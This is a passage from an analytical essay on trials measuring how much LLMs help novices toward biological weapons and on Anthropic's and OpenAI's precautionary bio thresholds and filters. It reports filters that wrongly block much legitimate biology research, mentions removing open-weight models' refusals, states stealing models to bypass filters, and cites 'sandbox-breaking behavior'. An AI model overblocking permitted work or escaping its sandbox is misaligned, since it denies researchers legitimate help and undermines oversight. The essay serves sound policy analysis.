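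OpenAI published a larger study in the same month. It recruited 50 people with doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in the subject. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked alone on written questions about five stages of one imagined attack. With GPT-4, average accuracy scores were 0.88 points out of 10 higher for the experts and 0.25 higher for the students. OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift and said it was not statistically significant.

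Critics objected to how OpenAI had decided which results were statistically significant. Researchers who test many outcomes are likely to find some apparent effects by chance. With 20 independent tests and no real effect, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent standard is 64 per cent. OpenAI had therefore set a stricter standard for each test. Walsh reports that the results would have been significant without this correction. The correction is normal practice in science, where a false discovery is embarrassing, but it makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect, which is the worse mistake in a safety test.

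Walsh also faults the marking because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps, and so scored about the same as someone who had found nothing. He thinks both studies' conclusions go too far, because participants only gathered information or wrote plans and did not try to create a threat.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a clearer gain in the technical document released with Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent of the marks, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic took the result into account when it tightened the model's safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that trials of this kind had only 8 to 10 participants and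 tested one model at a time.

A plan's mark is also not its probability of success, because a plan can get most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail. A plan that gets 63 per cent and one that gets 25 per cent may both be certain to fail.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of practical work, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

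Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed from a stocked laboratory. The preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

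Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in the LLM group would have succeeded instead of four. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions, makes the same criticism.

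Other results favoured the LLMs. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that LLMs made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered.

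Gains on separate steps could multiply into a large overall gain. If LLMs made each of the three central tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the tasks were independent, a person would be 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. Hong and colleagues used a model to estimate the gain for all three together and found only a 1.3-fold increase, perhaps because the hardest tasks stopped most people in both groups.

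In the transcripts, the LLMs gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. This may be why they did not help more, as beginners may not have known enough to spot the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

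### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues published a very different result in the same month. Their participants, also novices, worked on eight sets of biology problems that required only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47, who could program, did the longer design and coding tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could use LLMs.

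LLMs raised the average share of correct answers from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 4.16 figure beside the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right, but the laboratory figure is a ratio of success rates, so it is fairer to compare it with 3.5.

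Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs outscored biology experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. But LLMs alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices may have rejected good advice or asked for it badly.

On one set of problems, about designing a virus, the LLM group did no better than the internet group, scoring 53 per cent against 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the task depended on, and they suspect that this removed the LLMs' advantage in finding it. The result is unreliable because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some of the models refused to answer.

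### A trial with 2026 models

No laboratory trial comparable to Hong and colleagues' seems to have appeared with 2026 models. The newest trial tested only written plans. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, and they could use no other source.

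Outside specialists drew up a marking scheme with 14 requirements, and one specialist applied it. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, and so did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial could not measure that directly, because nobody worked without AI. Still, 17 of the 20 people scored nothing even with an AI model, so the models cannot have helped most of them much on this test. The person who scored 56 remains a concern, because a government worried about terrorism cares more about the most able novice than the typical one. One success in ten people is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

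The comparison with Kimi K3 does suit the separate question of whether publishing Beam would add to what people could already do. But a series of such comparisons can hide a large change. If each of ten successive models gave 10 per cent more help than the one before, every release would look harmless, yet the last model would give about 2.6 times as much help as the one that preceded the first.

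Beam's low score may also be partly due to refusals. In a separate test, it refused 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36 per cent. If refusals explain part of the gap, the trial is a weaker measure of Beam's knowledge. A company that publishes a model's weights also cannot be sure that users won't remove its refusals.

Beam also answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly in a written test about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. SecureBio, which supplied the human comparison, says that a score of 31 per cent beats the median expert biologist. Yet nine out of ten beginners using Beam made no progress. A written test measures how well a model answers questions phrased by a specialist, but beginners have to work out what to ask.

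### What the scripts leave out

The studies differ in almost everything that a designer can choose:

| Study | Who played the attacker | Compared with | What stood in for a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT classroom, 2023 | Students and instructors | Nobody | What the groups reported |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Researchers in teams of three | Teams with the internet only | A written plan |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Biologists and biology students | People with the internet only | Written answers |
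| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups of volunteers | People with the internet only | A written plan |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Beginners, mostly undergraduates | People with the internet only | A harmless virus |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Beginners | People with the internet only | Answers and designs on a computer |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | People without scientific training | People with another AI model | A written plan |

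Only Hong and colleagues' participants did laboratory work, and they did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without arousing suspicion or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. No trial covered the stages after a group has made the agent, although Leitenberg's case against Atlantic Storm relied partly on how much trouble well-funded state programmes had with them. Nobody could ethically run a trial of those stages, so the evidence comes from the steps that are easiest and safest to test.

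*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants made a similar argument. They thought that storing, transporting and delivering an agent would remain too difficult for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, and that new technology could not replace the many skills involved. They also thought that almost no terrorist organisation wants biological weapons. However, the summary also says that the technical barriers "seem low" and that nobody has a good explanation for why attacks are so rare. Specialists who do not know which barrier has been holding attackers back cannot be confident that AI leaves it in place.

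In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation at George Mason University, examines these barriers through interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Much of what the scientists knew was tacit, meaning that they had learned it by practice and could not fully write it down, such as how to recognise by eye that a culture is unhealthy. She also argues that weapons programmes depend on teams that stay together and share what they learn, which secrecy makes difficult. In her view, documents alone rarely transfer a weapon from one group to another. LLMs mostly produce text, so they would seem poorly suited to providing tacit knowledge.

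The laboratory trial supports her only in part. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, and Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Participants may have picked up some of the skill from videos. They did much worse at assembling DNA, which required them to choose the right sequences and materials and so is closer to book knowledge. The trial did not test her argument about teams and organisation, because everyone worked alone.

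A trial's results also depend on who plays the attacker. Most of the recent trials used beginners, because the fear is that AI will let people make weapons they otherwise could not. But the experts in OpenAI's study gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, perhaps because they could tell good advice from bad. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters had worked on anthrax for 20 years. A trial with beginners cannot show whether AI would help someone like him work faster or take on a weapon outside his own field.

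In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, reviewed the published research on both LLMs and AI design tools. It found the research to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. It also criticized studies of LLMs for concentrating on access to information. Hong and colleagues' later trial partly addresses that criticism, with a published plan, a large sample and real laboratory work.

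### Who runs the studies

Many of the people who test for the danger work for organisations that have warned about it. One person from SecureBio co-wrote the MIT paper and several co-wrote the paper on Zhang and colleagues' trial. SecureBio also developed several of the tests used in that trial and in Reflection AI's. The funders of the laboratory trial included Sentinel Bio, which pays for work on preventing pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which approved publication. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

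An AI company that wants to publish a model benefits from a finding that the model is harmless, as Reflection AI did, while one that wants a reputation for power or for caution may gain from the opposite finding. Critics have interests too. Several of Peppin's co-authors worked for Cohere, an AI company that would presumably benefit from lighter rules. Walsh notes that paying outsiders to do the research does not solve the problem, because they may not have access to unreleased models.

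The best protection is a design that makes it hard for anyone to get the answer they want. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants began, and the staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. They changed the standard for success in the virus-making task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen a standard that favoured one side. In Reflection AI's trial, one specialist marked every plan, and the report does not say whether the marker knew which model each participant had used.

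### How a controlled trial differs from Dark Winter

Critics could call all these studies enactments in Collier's sense. The MIT exercise is comparable to Dark Winter, whose designers had largely decided how the epidemic would grow. The trials with a control group are different because their design does not determine their results. Hong and colleagues chose the tasks and the marking, but could not decide which group would do better.

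A control group also removes many of the designer's errors. An unrealistically well-stocked laboratory helps both groups, so the difference between them may still be informative. Dark Winter had no control group, so its rate of ten infections per patient directly affected the result. To use one, its organisers would have had to run the same epidemic for two sets of players, one with 12 million doses of vaccine and one with 40 million, and compare the outcomes.

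Several of the controlled studies did not find the danger they were designed to detect, including RAND's and OpenAI's in 2024. The laboratory trial did not find it on its main measure either, although its sponsors were worried about biological weapons and its designers had expected LLMs to double the success rate. An exercise like Dark Winter could not have produced a null result, because the players had agreed at the start that terrorists had released smallpox.

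The designer's choice of difficulty still matters at the extremes. If almost everyone fails the task, as in Reflection AI's trial, even a real uplift will be nearly invisible. If almost everyone succeeds, there is little room for AI to help. A poor choice of difficulty can therefore settle a trial's outcome, somewhat as a poor choice of transmission rate can settle an exercise's. Readers of a trial can see the mistake in the results, though, which Dark Winter's audience could not.

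A controlled trial also cannot measure how likely an attack is. Uplift is a multiplier, and the probability it multiplies has to come from the expert judgements and models discussed earlier. If a group has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic without AI, a 1.4-fold gain raises it to 0.14 per cent. If the chance is one in a million, the same gain is negligible.

### How long a null result lasts

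People who worry about AI reply that null results go out of date. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time AI companies had released better models. Two new models came out while the trial was running. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that a participant at a June 2025 meeting said the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

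The reply is convincing for work on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models already match or exceed human experts at several multi-step biology tasks that require software. The null results of early 2024, Anthropic's 2.5-fold gain and Zhang and colleagues' 3.5-fold gain do not establish a trend, because the studies used different tasks, participants and marking schemes.

It is less certain how much AI helps with laboratory work. If beginners fail because of clumsy technique, a better-informed chatbot may not help them much. But many participants in Hong and colleagues' trial failed because the models gave them wrong sequences, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Four in ten of those with LLMs never uploaded a photograph of their work, so using the models better could also help. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, a laboratory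 robot successfully assembled DNA using instructions written by a model. This took a well-equipped laboratory and does not show that an amateur could do it, but it weakens the argument that AI can only supply text.

The reply can also be used to dismiss any reassuring result, because there will always be a newer model. Lakoff noticed the same difficulty with preparedness after Hurricane Katrina, when each failure became a reason for more preparedness. To avoid this, researchers could say before a trial which result would make them worry less and for how long. Positive results also become outdated. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI answers that search engines now show, so their internet group used a version of the internet that ordinary people no longer use. The Federation of American Scientists warns policymakers against assuming either that impressive answers mean real ability or that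 today's obstacles will last.

Researchers could measure the change directly by repeating the laboratory trial with the same tasks and newer models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the 6.6 per cent who succeeded without LLMs, they would need roughly 300 people in each group. That is about four times as many as in the first trial, which was too small for such difficult tasks. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models. A trial with 600 people would take months to organise and eight weeks to run, while leading companies release new models every few months. This may be one reason why their staff still rely on written plans.

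## Precautionary thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI companies cannot run a large laboratory trial before every release, but they still have to decide how tightly to restrict each new model. Anthropic and OpenAI decide this under written policies. Since May 2025, both have applied strict safeguards against biological misuse to models without having established that the models were dangerous enough to need them.

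### From test results to a decision

Anthropic based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on if-then commitments. Anthropic later explained that if a model had certain dangerous abilities, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Companies call the level of ability that triggers the safeguards a capability threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic weakened that promise in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

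A decision under the policy starts from a threat model. The one Anthropic has used most for biology involves attackers who have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and want a weapon of a known type. An AI model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help such people make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Staff collect evidence from automated tests, uplift trials and sessions in which specialists play the attacker. Anthropic's experts then write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the technical document published with the model in June 2026.

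OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure, with two levels, High and Critical. The Decoder explains that OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI measures this help against the tools that existed in 2021, so a new model can be rated High even if earlier chatbots were already as good.

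The tests measure something narrower than the thresholds describe. The research group Epoch AI found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These are easy to repeat and compare, but somebody has to judge what a score implies. Reflection AI's model, for example, beat most specialists on a written test but was almost useless to beginners.

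The wording of a threshold can make that judgement harder. In a critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complains that the framework does not make clear whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them to count as High. If a model enabled one novice in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 people would produce one extra success on average. No trial of a few hundred could detect that, although a government might worry about it a great deal.

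### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a name modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. It wrote in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. Its policy required the higher level for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company could not place sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had considered the same step for its previous model, Sonnet 3.7, and decided that the model did not need it. Anthropic later described the Opus 4 step as precautionary, because the model's improving test results meant that the company could no longer confidently rule out the danger.

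The protections included classifiers, which are small AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic aimed the protections at long, step-by-step help with a weapon, not at single facts that anyone could look up. It also wanted practice in running them before it needed them. If it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, it might remove or adjust them.

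### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. It treated the agent as High capability in biology, though it acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). The agent refuses requests that might help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI's systems flag suspicious ones for experts to review. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same designation in almost the same words.

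In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomed the decision. But ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent* noted that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had released o3 that April without the High label. Higher scores therefore cannot fully explain why the agent received the label. The agent's new ability to act on a computer may have mattered, or OpenAI may have become more cautious about the evidence it already had.

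### Known weapons and new ones

By 2026 Anthropic had two biological thresholds. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training obtain chemical or biological weapons of a known type. CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model had. It added that it may examine such questions in less detail once it has adequate safeguards, because the answers then matter less to its overall assessment. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves a company with little reason to find out whether its precaution was necessary.

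Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious mistakes, but Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed CB-2 came from a peaceful exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs led by general microbiologists beat all three led by specialists in plant disease. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But no pair worked without the model, so nobody knows how large that advantage was, and with only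 six pairs a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected.

Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. That judgement would have been much harder to defend under the old wording. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold to track the threat better. That may be so, since a good textbook could also "significantly help" an attacker, but changing a threshold as a model approaches it invites suspicion.

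Anthropic restricted the model anyway. It released the same underlying system in two forms, Mythos 5 for approved users and Fable 5 for everyone else, and gave Fable 5 new filters that blocked nearly all biology. The safeguards therefore depended on how worried the company was, which the threshold only partly indicated.

Anthropic (2026) followed the same pattern in the autumn. It treated Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, judged all three to be below CB-2, and put broader biology filters on Opus 5.5 than on the other two. It ran only automated tests on Haiku, the smallest, and reasoned that Haiku could not have reached CB-2 because more capable models had not. A mistake about the strongest model would therefore carry over to the weaker ones.

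In November 2026 Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. Thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from the system card. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, while work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agreed with the decision and asked what score would have changed it.

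### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold gain from LLMs, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. With a range this wide, the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. A critic who had to prove that LLMs help would fail because the range includes 1, meaning no effect, and a company that had to rule out a doubling would fail because it also includes 2.

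In ordinary science, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims an effect. A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a danger shifts that burden to whoever claims the model is safe. Smaller trials leave a wider range of plausible effects, which makes danger harder to rule out, so weak evidence leads to stricter safeguards. A cautious company that wants to remove its safeguards therefore has an incentive to run better tests.

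The phrase resembles possibilistic reasoning because it has no probability attached. But the companies' practice is less extreme than Cheney's doctrine. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold, so test results could change the outcome, and nobody at either company proposed treating a small chance as a certainty. However, neither company has said how much doubt is enough for it to act. If Anthropic announced that it would act whenever it saw a 10 per cent chance that a model had crossed the threshold, outsiders could check its forecasts against later evidence.

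In principle, a company could reverse a designation if a large trial showed that beginners gained almost nothing from the model, provided the trial ended before the company released a stronger one. Anthropic has loosened its filters, but because it learned to target them better, and since May 2025 it has extended CB-1 treatment even to its smallest model.

Developers can resolve uncertainty about a model's capabilities sooner in some fields than in biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Within four weeks, it had classified Astra as its first model at that level. Researchers can measure how often a model succeeds in attacking a copy of a computer network, but they cannot let anyone build a real biological weapon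 to see whether the model helped.

### What the precaution costs researchers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company accepted so many wrongly blocked requests. Harmless and dangerous work often look alike. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on snake venom. Waiting for better filters would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

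The filters were unpopular, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. In August 2026 Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent, which mostly helped patients, students and doctors. The filters still covered virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional researchers could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further 40 per cent fall in blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Researchers can apply for fuller access through a verification programme, and Fable passes blocked requests to a less capable model.

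Suppose, as a hypothetical example of when such filters are worthwhile, that one biology request in a million comes from somebody planning a weapon. A filter that blocks all of these and 1 per cent of the rest stops about 10,000 innocent requests for each dangerous one. If each wrongly blocked request costs a researcher $10 in lost time, the filter costs $100,000 per dangerous request. It pays for itself if at least one dangerous request in ten million would otherwise have led to a $1 trillion epidemic.

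The case for narrow filters is strong even if attacks are very unlikely. Blocking all biology costs a hundred times as much, so it is justified only if at least one dangerous request in 100,000 would end in disaster. The $10 estimate may be far too low if a blocked researcher loses a discovery and not just a few minutes.

### Hype, advantage and the imagined attacker

A sceptic can argue that a company advertises its model's power whenever it warns that the model might help to make weapons. Anthropic's behaviour only partly fits this view, because it annoyed paying customers by blocking most of biology on its best public model. But the broad filters were also partly a way to sell that model sooner, since the company might otherwise have held it back.

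The companies may also gain from the rules they inspire. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have been a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. If regulators copy a leading company's threshold, they may impose costs that the company has already paid but its smaller rivals have not. The safeguards can still be useful, but this is a good reason for regulators to write the thresholds themselves.

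The thresholds, like the Atlantic Storm exercise, also depend on imagined attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic offered some evidence of real ones. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* made the stronger claim that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. The company's own wording leaves open whether anyone intended to make a weapon. Because the cases involved scientists, they provide little evidence about the beginners in CB-1.

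Anthropic can also cite the threat from states, since American intelligence agencies think several countries probably still run offensive biological weapons programmes. Its safeguards are weakest against states. Anthropic wrote that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5 without its filters, for example by stealing the model, but it did not think any state was making this a priority.

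The developers' best argument is that restricting a harmless model does less damage than releasing a dangerous one without filters. Unnecessary restrictions inconvenience researchers, but a company can loosen them later, as Anthropic did within two months, whereas it cannot take back help that a dangerous model has already given. Tests also fall behind. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out a separate threshold, for automating AI research, was becoming harder and more subjective. These are reasons to act before the evidence is complete, but a company should still say what evidence would make it stop.

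### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders supplied much of the evidence on Mythos 5. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte played attackers, the company Frontier Design ran the crop exercise, and independent specialists graded the uplift trials. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and its own officer made the decision. Frontier Design, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, tested the underlying model before the release of Mythos 5.2. METR's published conclusions cover AI research, not biology.

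Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of its risk reports. The Next Web reported that the trust had not asked for one, and that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its biological weapons filters were off, which outsiders learned only because the company disclosed it.

Security is even harder to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, which also criticizes OpenAI's tests, calls the company's standard for protecting High models vague and says that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it.
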